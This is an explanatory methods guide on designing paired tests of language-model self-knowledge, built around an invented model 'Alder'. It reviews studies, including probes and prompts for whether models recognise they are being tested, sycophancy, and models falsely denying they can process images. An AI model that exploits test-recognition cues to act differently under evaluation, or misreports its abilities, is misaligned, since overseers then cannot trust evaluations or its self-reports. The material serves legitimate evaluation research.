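A model is instructed to decline a question in one task and to reply in French in the other, so its score on either task depends partly on how well it follows instructions.

In the French-or-English task, Alder should reply in French if its training data ends before a given year. Even if it knows its cutoff date, it can fail by misreading the condition or writing in both languages. It can also pass without knowing the date, for example by switching to French whenever a prompt mentions French.

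### Supplying the fact

In the supplied-fact control, the tester adds "your training data ends in June 2025" to the prompt and reruns the task. The task no longer requires self-knowledge, so any remaining errors come from carrying it out.

Suppose Alder and the unrelated model Cedar both score 62% on 200 versions of the task, where guessing would score 50%. When the tester supplies each model's cutoff date, Alder scores 94% and Cedar 68%. Alder can carry out the instruction, so its original score is low because it doesn't know its cutoff or doesn't use it. Cedar makes many errors even when it only has to read the date, so its original score is weak evidence of what it knows.

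The tester can express each score as a share of what the model could have gained over guessing:

(score without the fact − 50) / (score with the fact − 50)

This gives 12/44, or 27%, for Alder and 12/18, or 67%, for Cedar. Cedar's 95% interval runs from about 20% to more than 100%, because dividing by a small number magnifies sampling error. The calculation assumes that a model guesses evenly between the languages whenever it lacks the fact or mishandles the instruction. If the supplied-fact score is close to 50%, the tester should fix the task instead of correcting the score.

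Supplying the date also reminds the model to use it. Alder may know its cutoff but fail to recall it when asked which language to use. If Alder reliably states June 2025 in the verbal half of the test, which takes place in other conversations, its low score on the behavioral half is a failure to use a fact it has.

Kim and Moon applied a similar control to forecasts in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* The models' forecasts missed by about 12 percentage points on average, whether the models saw their full record or only how many of 15 earlier questions of each kind they had answered correctly. Repeating the supplied percentage would have missed by only 9 points. When a forecast differed from that percentage, it was higher 89% of the time. Some of the models' overconfidence therefore remained even when they were given their record, and a tester who never supplied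 the record would have attributed all of the overconfidence to poor self-knowledge.

### A twin task about an ordinary fact

When the tester supplies the date, the model doesn't have to recall it, but recall is a general skill as well as part of self-knowledge. A twin task still requires recall, but of an ordinary fact that the model knows. For example, the instruction could be "reply in French if the first iPhone went on sale before 2008, otherwise in English". The phone went on sale in June 2007, so the years 2006 to 2009 require the same four replies as 2024 to 2027 do for Alder's cutoff.

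Suppose Alder scores 88% on the twin task, where it has to recall an ordinary date. That is 6 points lower than when it reads a date in the prompt, but its score drops by 32 points when it has to recall its own cutoff. Poor recall in general can't explain most of that 32-point drop, though it could if Alder had scored 64% on the twin task.

The tester should use only ordinary facts that the model states correctly in a separate conversation, since an error on an unknown fact doesn't measure how well the model follows the instruction. Familiarity is also a problem, as it is for matched verbal questions. The iPhone's launch date appears in far more text than any model's cutoff date, so it may be easier to recall. Using several dates, including obscure ones, shows how much the twin score depends on familiarity.

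### Reversing the instruction

A model that always replies in French will pass every version in which French is correct. The tester can expose this habit by swapping the languages, so that the same fact requires a reply in the other language. Swapping alone is not enough, as the table shows for Alder.

| Instruction | Right reply | Always French | Always English | Language named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
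| French if your data ends before 2026, otherwise English | French | Right | Wrong | Right |
| English if your data ends before 2026, otherwise French | English | Wrong | Right | Right |
| French if your data ends before 2025, otherwise English | English | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| English if your data ends before 2025, otherwise French | French | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

A model that always uses the first language named passes both versions of the task when the year is 2026, even though the two versions name the languages in opposite order. Its score drops to 50% only when the tester also includes a year that makes the condition false.

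Models often have answering habits that can be mistaken for self-knowledge. When Kim and Moon asked models which of two kinds of task they would do better on, 67% of the answers named the kind shown first. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so favoring the first option produced ties instead of false evidence of self-knowledge.

A false belief about the training cutoff can produce the same replies as a habit of using the language named first. If Alder places its cutoff in 2021, it will treat all four conditions as true and use that language every time. The twin task separates the two explanations because the habit would lower Alder's score there too, while the false belief would not.

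A stricter score gives credit only when a model gets all four versions right. A model that follows any of the three habits then scores zero, and one that guesses randomly scores about 6%. But a model that knows the date and carries out each instruction correctly 90% of the time would get full credit on only 66% of the sets, so the tester should report the ordinary average as well.

Reversal also shows whether one reply is harder to produce than the other. Suppose Alder is right 98% of the time when the reply should be in English and 60% of the time when it should be in French. The average of 79% doesn't show that Alder strongly favors English. If the twin task has the same imbalance, it comes from the language and not the self-fact. The tester could then switch to replies that Alder doesn't favor one way or the other, such as ending the message with "lamp" or "river".

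### What should the tester do with invalid replies?

Some replies cannot be scored because they mix the languages, discuss the question without answering it, or stop partway through. Dropping them can inflate a score, because models may produce more of them on questions they can't answer correctly.

Suppose a tester sets Alder tasks based on 100 different self-facts, each with two possible replies. Alder knows 40 of the facts and gets all of those tasks right. Of the other 60, it guesses on 20 and gets 10 right, and gives an unscorable reply to the remaining 40. The same behavior then supports three scores:

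| Scoring | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop invalid replies | 50 / 60 | 83% |
| Count invalid replies as wrong | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Assume an even guess for each invalid reply | 70 / 100 | 70% |

Alder appears to know most of the facts if the tester drops its invalid replies, but it scores at the level of guessing if the tester counts them as wrong, even though it knows 40 facts. The tester should report format compliance (60%) and accuracy among valid replies (83%) separately.

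Excluding invalid replies changes accuracy only slightly when there are few of them. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that leaving out the 1.5% of exam replies without a final option raised accuracy to 0.530. Counting those replies as wrong would have given an accuracy of about 0.522.

Some researchers set a minimum level of compliance. Kim and Moon included a model in an analysis only if at least 90% of its self-assessments had the required form. This limits how much the missing replies could change the score. If 90% of replies are valid and 83% of those are right, the score on the full set must be between 75% and 85%, whatever the missing replies would have been. If only 60% are valid, with the same accuracy, the score could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

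The rule can still affect a comparison. One of Kim and Moon's models passed it for forecasts but failed it for direct choices between two kinds of task, so the results for the two formats came from slightly different sets of models. A model can also pass overall while complying less often on the self-task. If 99% of its twin-task replies and 91% of its self-task replies are valid, both rates are above the limit, but the 8-point difference may be as large as the effect under study. The tester should therefore set the limit in advance and apply it separately to each half of the pair and each control.

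A better check is to treat invalid replies as a result. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English and counts how often a model answers an item in only one of the two languages. The same method works for self-tasks and their twins. Suppose that in 200 pairs, Alder gives an invalid reply to only the self-task 24 times and to only the twin 6 times. If the subject made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tests. Something about the self-task is making Alder's replies invalid, and dropping those replies would hide the effect.

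### Refusal and constant denial

A model can follow the required format and still give a stock answer. In Kim and Moon's study, some models, mostly the three from Mistral, forecast 0% accuracy on many kinds of task, often adding that they could not process images, although they could. These replies had the right form, so the 90% rule did not remove them.

The zeros made self-knowledge look better than it was. Kim and Moon compared each model's forecast of how much better it would do on perception than on reasoning with the actual difference. Across models, the correlation was +0.38 with the zeros and +0.14 without them. The zeros also pulled down the average forecast, which hid some overconfidence. The models overestimated their accuracy by 11.5 points on average with the zeros included, and by 16.4 points with the zeros treated as missing.

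Denial is especially misleading in a paired test because it can make the two halves agree. Suppose Alder always says that it can't know its own error rate, and always asks for a calculator. Its words and actions match, which could lead the tester to conclude that it knows its limits, even though it would say and do the same if it never made errors.

Control items that call for a different response can reveal a habit of denying knowledge or ability. If Alder says it can't know its training cutoff even when the prompt states the date, it is not reporting a gap in its knowledge. If it asks for a calculator to add 2 and 3, it is not basing the request on how often it gets such sums wrong. The tester should report the rate of refusals and denials on these controls next to the rate on the self-knowledge items.

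Conversely, a model might have self-knowledge but deny it. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether withholding or a preference for flattering answers explained the poor self-reports in their study. They found suppression only in some cases, and removing it did not restore self-knowledge.

### Separating the format of a task from its content

Format can also affect a comparison when every reply is valid. Suppose Alder gets the following scores when the tester presents each kind of task both as an exam question and as a casual message:

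| | Exam format | Casual format |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | 86% | 72% |
| Self-fact | 70% | 56% |

A tester who asked about ordinary facts in exam format and about self-facts in casual messages would find a gap of 30 points. With the format held constant, the gap is 16 points, and the other 14 come from the difference in format. Testing each kind of content in each format, which is called a factorial design, lets the tester measure the two effects separately.

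*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used this design to check claims that models can recognize when someone is testing them. Researchers had trained probes to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using a model's activations. But the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from chats, so a probe could succeed by recognizing multiple-choice questions.

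Devbunova therefore built all four combinations. Exam questions and real user messages were the usual pair. To these she added user messages that another model had rewritten as exam questions, and the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test. She then trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual pair | Probe trained on all four kinds |
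|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue lines from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the format. Prompt length did not explain the probe's results, because the exam questions and user messages were matched for length. Formal language did not explain them either, because the probe classified almost none of the user messages as tests after they were rewritten in an academic tone.

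The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Its training data included examples of all four kinds, so it may have learned to recognize each source instead of a general difference between tests and ordinary use. A single opening line of dialogue contains little to mark it as a test, yet the probe identified every one. Testing the probe on sources outside its training data would help settle this. Devbunova also studied only one model and used only linear probes.

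### What happened to 37 models when format no longer helped

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models from seven families to judge whether 500 chat transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. The best model had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.819 for human annotators. Training to follow instructions raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a model with ten times as many parameters scored only about 0.07 higher.

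The gain from instruction training may come from models using information more reliably in their answers, rather than from recognizing tests better. A model without this training may contain the same information. Here too, the tester could run a supplied-fact control by stating in the prompt that a transcript comes from a test, asking the same question, and seeing how much of the gain remains when the model only has to report what it has read.

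Nayan and colleagues then gave 32 models Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both new scores are close to guessing. The two models seem to have relied on the format, because they classified more than 90% of the exam questions correctly but almost none of the user messages rewritten as exam questions.

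The size of the fall is less certain than its cause, because the two scores come from different prompts. The transcripts were conversations, while the second set contained single messages with much less context. The labels are also debatable, because a person who saw only the rewritten version of a user's question, with four answer options, might reasonably call it a test.

The ranking of models changed too. Gemma 3 1B had the best score on the crossed prompts, 0.622, although models of that size had been close to guessing on the transcripts. Phi-4-mini scored 0.329, far enough below 0.5 to show that it distinguished the two groups but labeled them the wrong way round. Across models, scores on the two sets were not significantly correlated, so which models a tester judged most aware would depend on which set they used.

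An instruction about the format of a reply can also change its content. In another experiment, models answered 400 questions about whether they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues added a request to reason step by step and return the reasoning and answer in separate labeled fields. The overall accuracy of one small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, rose by 11 points, but its accuracy fell by 75.5 points on test prompts and rose by 98 on ordinary prompts. The model had switched from nearly always reporting a test to nearly always reporting ordinary use. Reporting accuracy separately for test and ordinary prompts reveals this kind of switch.

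Statements in the prompt also had a strong effect. When the researchers added a passage saying that the assistant was being tested, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. The entire fall came from ordinary prompts, which the model now tended to label as tests. A probe on the model's activations could still distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, so the model may have had the relevant information but followed the added statement instead.

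### Why the two halves need separate sessions

A model's own earlier answer can influence it in the same way. Suppose the tester asks Alder for its cutoff, and it wrongly answers March 2023. If the French-or-English task follows in the same conversation, Alder can treat that date as the supplied fact. Its replies will then match its false statement for every year. If it had guessed the correct date, June 2025, by luck, it would pass both halves.

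The tester should run each half in a fresh conversation, because a new turn in the same conversation leaves the earlier answer in the prompt. The tester should also turn off any memory feature and keep the date out of the system prompt. To see how much a shared conversation matters, the tester can replace Alder's answer with a date it would not have given. If Alder then acts on the planted date, it is following the text in the prompt.

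Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviors, such as how they intended to act in a card game, and then a task that measured the behavior. To measure the effect of separating the two parts, they ran them once in the same conversation and once in separate ones. Neither part included an instruction to be consistent. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and calculated the correlation across these settings between what each model reported and what it did.

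| Behavior | Link in one conversation | Link across separate conversations | Consistency of the behavior between the two setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The link for sycophancy vanished when the questionnaire was no longer in view during the task. Models gave similar self-reports in both setups (a correlation of 0.59), so the link vanished mainly because their behavior changed. Each questionnaire asked the model to evaluate a policy, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just evaluated. The link of 0.47 therefore arose because the conversation influenced the task, and a tester could have mistaken it for self-knowledge.

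The link for honesty mostly remained, but it depended on a few models. Across all the behaviors, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive link in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's link fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The link for implicit bias also held, but stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers, the opposite of what we would expect from self-knowledge. The researchers attribute both to training. The analysis may also contribute to this result, because it reverses the sign of the behavior score depending on which of two opposite policies the questionnaire described. A model that always prefers the unbiased policy and always gives stereotyped answers could therefore produce a stable negative correlation without any change in its intentions or behavior.

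Separation can also hide a real link if a model's true tendencies vary too little to correlate with anything. They may hardly vary across the settings, because a different random seed does not give a model a different character. Kocielnik and colleagues addressed this by assigning the models 30 different personas. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore the link in any of the nine models that had lacked it. For honesty, the link fell further, to 0.38. A paired test avoids much of this problem by comparing both halves with a known fact, such as June 2025, instead of relying on variation between settings.

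### Can an instruction move both halves without a shared cause?

The wording of an instruction could improve results on both halves of a paired test, even when they run in separate sessions. In a follow-up from October 2026, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues examined this by changing models' activations instead of their prompts. They added patterns associated with taking risks to the activations of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then measured what the models said about their appetite for risk on two questionnaires, and how much risk they took in two games.

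Some patterns came from task instructions, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible. Others came from descriptions of risk-taking people, general personality profiles, or the models' own choices in the games. The researchers compared each pattern's effect with the effects of random patterns of similar strength.

Patterns from descriptions and profiles moved self-reports clearly beyond the random range in 31 of 40 tests, but moved behavior that far in none of the 40 behavioral tests. Patterns from the models' own choices had large effects on behavior in all 16 tests but only weak effects on self-reports. Only patterns from task instructions often moved both, with clear effects on behavior in 11 of 16 tests and on self-reports in 24 of 32.

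That could mean that instructions change a tendency that affects both a model's statements and its behavior. To check, the researchers removed the parts of each pattern that matched surface cues, including references to large quantities. The patterns from instructions kept 32% of their effect on behavior (interval 18% to 47%), compared with 74% for the patterns from the models' own choices. Much of the apparent link between statements and behavior therefore came from cues such as "as many as possible", which push a model toward larger numbers whether or not it represents them as risky.

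The researchers also combined a pattern that moved behavior with one that moved self-reports in the opposite direction. In 69% to 89% of these combinations, depending on the model, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions. This should have been much harder to do if one internal tendency controlled both.

The 32% may underestimate what the instructions conveyed about risk. In the card game, taking more risk means flipping more cards, so removing cues about quantity also removes part of what the instruction asks for. A game in which the riskier choice was sometimes the smaller number would separate risk from quantity, just as reversing the languages separates knowledge of a training cutoff from a habit of replying in French.

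## How can the controls be combined in one paired test?

Each control rules out only one or two rival explanations, so a tester who wants to claim that a model has self-knowledge has to run several controls on the same items. The design below does this for Alder, using invented numbers.

### Items and scores

Alder has one training cutoff and a few technical limits, so most of its self-facts have to be error rates. The tester chooses many narrow kinds of problem, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers or naming the author of a novel, and gives Alder 20 problems of each kind. A kind stays in the test if Alder gets at least 15 or at most 5 of the 20 right. The tester continues until there are 200 kinds that Alder mostly gets right and 200 that it mostly gets wrong.

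Each of these 400 self-facts becomes four items:

| | About Alder | About a typical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal half | Do you get most problems of this kind right? | Does a typical AI assistant get most problems of this kind right? |
| Behavioral half | Reply in French if you get most problems of this kind right, otherwise in English. | Reply in French if a typical AI assistant gets most problems of this kind right, otherwise in English. |

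The tester scores all four against Alder's own results, so scores on the items in the right-hand column show how well a stereotype of assistants predicts those results. The tester runs each item in a new conversation and swaps the positions of the two languages in half of the behavioral items. In the supplied-fact control, the prompt also states the success rate. An unrelated model, Cedar, answers the items about Alder, with "Alder" in place of "you". Guessing would score 50% in every condition.

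| | Verbal half | Behavioral half | Behavioral half, fact supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder about itself | 80% | 68% | 92% |
| Alder about a typical assistant | 72% | 63% | 92% |
| Cedar about Alder | 71% | 61% | 94% |

### Three calculations

Alder scores 80 − 72 = 8 points higher on items about itself than on matched items in the verbal half, and 68 − 63 = 5 points higher in the behavioral half. If scores on the two versions of an item correlate at 0.4, the 95% interval runs from 3 to 13 points for the verbal half and from just below zero to 10 points for the behavioral half.

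**Share of the available range.** In the behavioral half, Alder scores 92% when it only has to read the fact, which is 42 points above guessing. Alder gains (68 − 50) / (92 − 50), or 43%, of those points when the item is about itself and 31% when the item is about a typical assistant. This gap of 12 percentage points is closer to the verbal result, where the 8-point advantage is 16% of the 50 points above guessing. Errors in carrying out the instruction had made the behavioral advantage look smaller.

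**Association between the halves.** Suppose that across the 400 facts, being right in the verbal half correlates at 0.40 with being right in the behavioral half. Facts that anyone could guess would produce such a correlation. The tester therefore averages Alder's two scores on the typical-assistant versions of each fact and removes what this average predicts. If it correlates at 0.48 with each half, the partial correlation is:

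(0.40 − 0.48 × 0.48) / (1 − 0.48²) ≈ 0.22

Its interval runs from 0.12 to 0.31, but the average is noisy because it comes from only two replies per fact. If noise makes up 30% of the average's variation, the corrected association is only 0.11. Westfall and Yarkoni describe this problem of unreliable controls, which the tester can reduce by running the typical-assistant items several times.

The association also rises when Alder has a false belief about itself, because Alder then gets the fact wrong in both halves. The association is evidence that the same belief affects Alder's statements and behavior, whereas the self-minus-matched differences show whether Alder's beliefs are more accurate than a stereotype.

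### What each pattern of results leaves open

| Advantage over the matched items | Explanations that remain | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| In both halves | Alder has specific self-knowledge. It knows what its model family is like. The word "you" changes how readily it says yes. Its developer trained each half separately. | Test a close relative. Score the "yes" and "no" facts separately. Teach a copy of Alder a new fact about itself. |
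| Only in the verbal half | Alder can state the facts but does not use them. It fails to recall them during another task. The behavioral half is too noisy. | Compare with the supplied-fact score and a twin task about ordinary facts. |
| Only in the behavioral half | Alder uses a signal that it cannot put into words. It gives stock or flattering answers when asked. Training gave it a useful habit. | Change the form of the question. Use a new behavior that no developer would have trained. |
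| In neither half | Alder has no specific self-knowledge. It resembles other assistants too closely for the test to show any. It answers about assistants by consulting its own case. There are too few items. | Keep only facts on which Alder and other assistants differ. Check whether the interval excludes a useful advantage. |

Asking a model about "you" instead of "a typical assistant" can raise its accuracy without adding knowledge. Suppose Alder answers "yes" too often about a typical assistant and less often about itself. It will then get more of the questions whose correct answer is "no" right, even if it is no better at telling its strong kinds of task from its weak ones.

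When only the behavioral half shows an advantage, the form of the verbal question may be the reason. *Don't Ask* (2026) reviews evidence that models' stated confidence clusters in a narrow, high range and only weakly or moderately follows the probabilities they give their own answers. A model could have useful information and lose most of it when it states its confidence as a number.

Cedar's scores help interpret all four patterns. Alder beats Cedar by 9 and 7 points, so the facts are less obvious to an outsider. If Cedar had tied with Alder, Alder's beliefs could still be true and specific, but the tester would have no case for privileged access. Alder's lead does not establish privileged access either, because Cedar has not studied Alder's record and may be worse at predicting any model.

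To claim an advantage in only one half, the tester has to test the difference between the two advantages directly, not just whether each is significant. In the worked example, the advantages differ by just 3 points, with an interval from about −4 to +10. A tester could still wrongly conclude that Alder's self-knowledge is only verbal, because the verbal interval excludes zero and the behavioral interval just includes it. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* describes the same error in genetics, where p-values of 0.009 and 0.011 fall on opposite sides of a 0.01 threshold although they are nearly identical. *Interaction effect*, a guide to such comparisons, adds that a non-significant result in one condition does not show that the effect is absent there.

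### A published test with a similar structure

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) used a text game that contains most of these cells. The model plays a character who sees others move objects between containers and enter and leave a room. It then learns who must name the contents of one container. It can ask for information, give information or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, and a correct answer earns the team one point.

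In the self-items, the model has to name the contents. It should ask its teammate if it left the room while others were still inside, because they may have changed something. In the matched items, the teammate has to name the contents, and the model should tell the teammate if the teammate missed a change. These are average scores for models that could not reason in writing before acting:

| | The model's own knowledge | The teammate's knowledge |
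|---|---|---|
| Asked who knows what | 61.5% | 95.0% |
| Choosing an action | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Choosing an action, with everyone's knowledge listed | 91.9% | 98.1% |

Always choosing the same action would score 50%. The models scored 34 points lower on the self-items in the verbal half and 36 points lower in the behavioral half. They gained only 8% of the available range above 50% when acting on their own knowledge, compared with 82% when acting on the teammate's. Poor instruction-following is an unlikely cause, because the models scored high when the knowledge was listed. Their low verbal score on the self-items shows that the problem is not confined to acting.

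The items are not perfectly matched, however. The model reads about the change that its teammate misses, but it has to infer that something might have changed in its own absence. Ten human players did about equally well on both kinds of item, so the extra inference is easy for people, but it could still explain the models' lower scores on items about themselves. The averages also cover large differences between models. In the verbal half, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50 points lower about itself than about its teammate, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored only 7.5 points lower.

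### How many items does the test need?

Statisticians call the difference between Alder's two advantages, (80 − 72) − (68 − 63), an interaction. It includes the sampling error of four scores. If the scores are independent and near one half, each has a variance of 0.25/n, where n is the number of items per cell. The four variances add up to 1/n, so the interaction's standard error is 1/√n.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. For a difference of 5 points:

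n = (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 3,100 items per cell

That is more than 12,000 replies in total. For the 3-point difference in the example, it would take about 8,700 items per cell.

Detecting a 5-point advantage averaged over both halves would take only about 780 items per cell, because its standard error is half that of the interaction. Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they modify, which increases the sample needed. The factor of 16 in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) comes from combining the doubled standard error with an interaction half the size of the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out that the expected size depends on the shape of the interaction. If Alder's 5-point advantage vanished in one half, the interaction would be 5 points, but if it only shrank to 3, the interaction would be 2. *With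 Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that language-processing experiments were often too small to detect the effects they were designed to test.

Pairing reduces the number of facts needed. The four items from one self-fact concern the same kind of task, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The tester can calculate the difference of differences within each fact and then average over facts, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If each pair of the four scores correlates at 0.4, the variance falls by 40%, and about 1,900 facts are enough to detect a 5-point effect.

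Running each item several times also helps, but with diminishing returns. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a model whose chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behavior and can make scores vary more between questions.

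### Why don't rewordings count as new items?

A tester who has only ten self-facts might write 310 wordings of each to reach 3,100 items. But if Alder has a false belief about a fact, it will probably get most of the wordings wrong. Suppose scores on two wordings of the same fact correlate at 0.6. The number of independent items that would give the same precision is:

3,100 / (1 + 309 × 0.6) ≈ 17

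Miller shows how large this effect can be. One mathematics benchmark has 2,500 questions translated from only 250 originals. Treating the translations as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while the correct one was 1.62. On a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

The tester should still use a few rewordings per fact, because they show whether an answer depends on phrasing, but should treat each fact as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, handles paired and clustered data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that with fewer than a few hundred facts, the usual formulas tend to give confidence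 intervals that are too narrow, and it recommends Bayesian and other methods suited to small samples.

More data does not average out the effects of the temperature or the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates these effects from random variation between items, wordings and runs, which does shrink with more data. If the tester scores 3,100 items with a faulty rule for recognizing French, adding more items will only make the wrong result look more precise. The tester should repeat the analysis with another reasonable rule and report both results.

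### What should the tester fix in advance?

This design offers many ways to reach a favorable result, such as dropping awkward replies or trying several outside models. Before scoring the main test, the tester should write down at least four decisions. For Alder, they could be:

- **Exclusions:** The test omits kinds of task on which Alder gets 6 to 14 of the 20 problems right. Invalid replies count as wrong, and the tester reports their number in each cell.
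- **Covariates:** The third calculation removes only the average score on the typical-assistant items.
- **Outside model:** Cedar, in a named version, receives prompts that the tester has already written.
- **Smallest difference that counts:** An advantage of less than 5 points is too small to matter.

The rule for excluding replies can determine a test's result. The registered plan for *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, was to average results by scenario and exclude empty replies. The main analysis instead used individual responses and scored GPT-5.2's empty replies as harmful omissions. Under the registered plan, five of the six models met the criterion for harmful omission, but GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08).

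The prompt matters as much, since changing the example questions changed the average partial correlation in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* Under the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), researchers therefore commit to the exact prompts, model versions and settings, and disclose any pilot tests.

A tester who has already run pilots on Alder could register the plan and apply it to Alder's successor. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) followed this approach. Its researchers tried their method on 14 existing models, registered every rule in March 2026, and then tested six models released later, so they could not have adjusted the rules to suit those six.

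Setting the smallest difference that counts allows a tester to draw a conclusion from a null result. If the interval for Alder's advantage runs from −3 to +4 points, the tester can say that any advantage is below 5 points. If it runs from −3 to +9, the result is undecided. Blandfort and Pawar fixed five possible conclusions, from equivalence to a substantial advantage, each tied to where the interval fell. They set their margin at a correlation of 0.05, one fifth of what their best method of asking models had achieved on the tuning conditions.

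The tester should also check that the procedure can give both a negative and a positive result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The earlier method it adapts also included cases with a known effect. In a paired test, the tester could create a known effect by training a copy of Alder on a new fact about itself.

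### Which controls come first on a small budget?

Fresh conversations, reversed instructions and a count of invalid replies add almost no work, so every tester should use them. The other controls vary greatly in how much work they add. The basic test takes 800 replies for 400 facts, but measuring the underlying error rates takes at least 8,000. Blandfort and Pawar likewise found that asking for predictions took far less work than measuring the behavior, so controls that reuse existing measurements add the least work.

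| Priority | Control | Extra replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same items about a typical assistant | 800 |
| 2 | The supplied fact, on a sample of 100 behavioral items | 100 |
| 3 | One outside model answering about Alder | 800 |
| 4 | The association between the halves across items | None |
| 5 | A comparison of 20 models that controls for capability | More than 160,000 |

The typical-assistant items come first because no positive result can be interpreted without them. An 80% score, for example, could reflect detailed self-knowledge or none at all. These items also take less work than items about another named model, because the tester would have to measure that model's error rates separately.

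The tester should run the supplied-fact control first, as a pilot, because it needs few items. A sample of 100 would estimate Alder's 92% score to within about 5 points. If Alder scored 60% instead, the tester could fix the task before running the rest of the test. The control still ranks second in importance, below the typical-assistant items, because it mainly explains low behavioral scores and cannot show where a correct answer came from.

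An outside model ranks third among the controls. Cedar will often rely on the same stereotype as Alder, so this control partly repeats the first. It moves to first place if the claim is that Alder has privileged access to facts about itself. The tester then needs the strongest available predictor and a close relative of Alder, and probably the money to train both on Alder's record.

The tester should always calculate the association between the halves, since doing so takes no extra work once the typical-assistant items exist. It deserves less weight than the accuracy differences because it needs hundreds of facts and is sensitive to noise in the control.

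A comparison across models comes last because measuring error rates for 20 models would take at least 160,000 replies, and 20 models would still be too few to tell a fairly strong link from none. The same money would pay for several thousand more facts about Alder.

A first test can also omit elaborate methods for eliciting honest answers. Blandfort and Pawar used roughly half of their prediction calls on a method that hides sensitive admissions. A model reports only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, and the researchers infer its answer about the sensitive behavior by comparing counts from lists with and without it. The resulting predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with behavior (interval −0.09 to +0.10).
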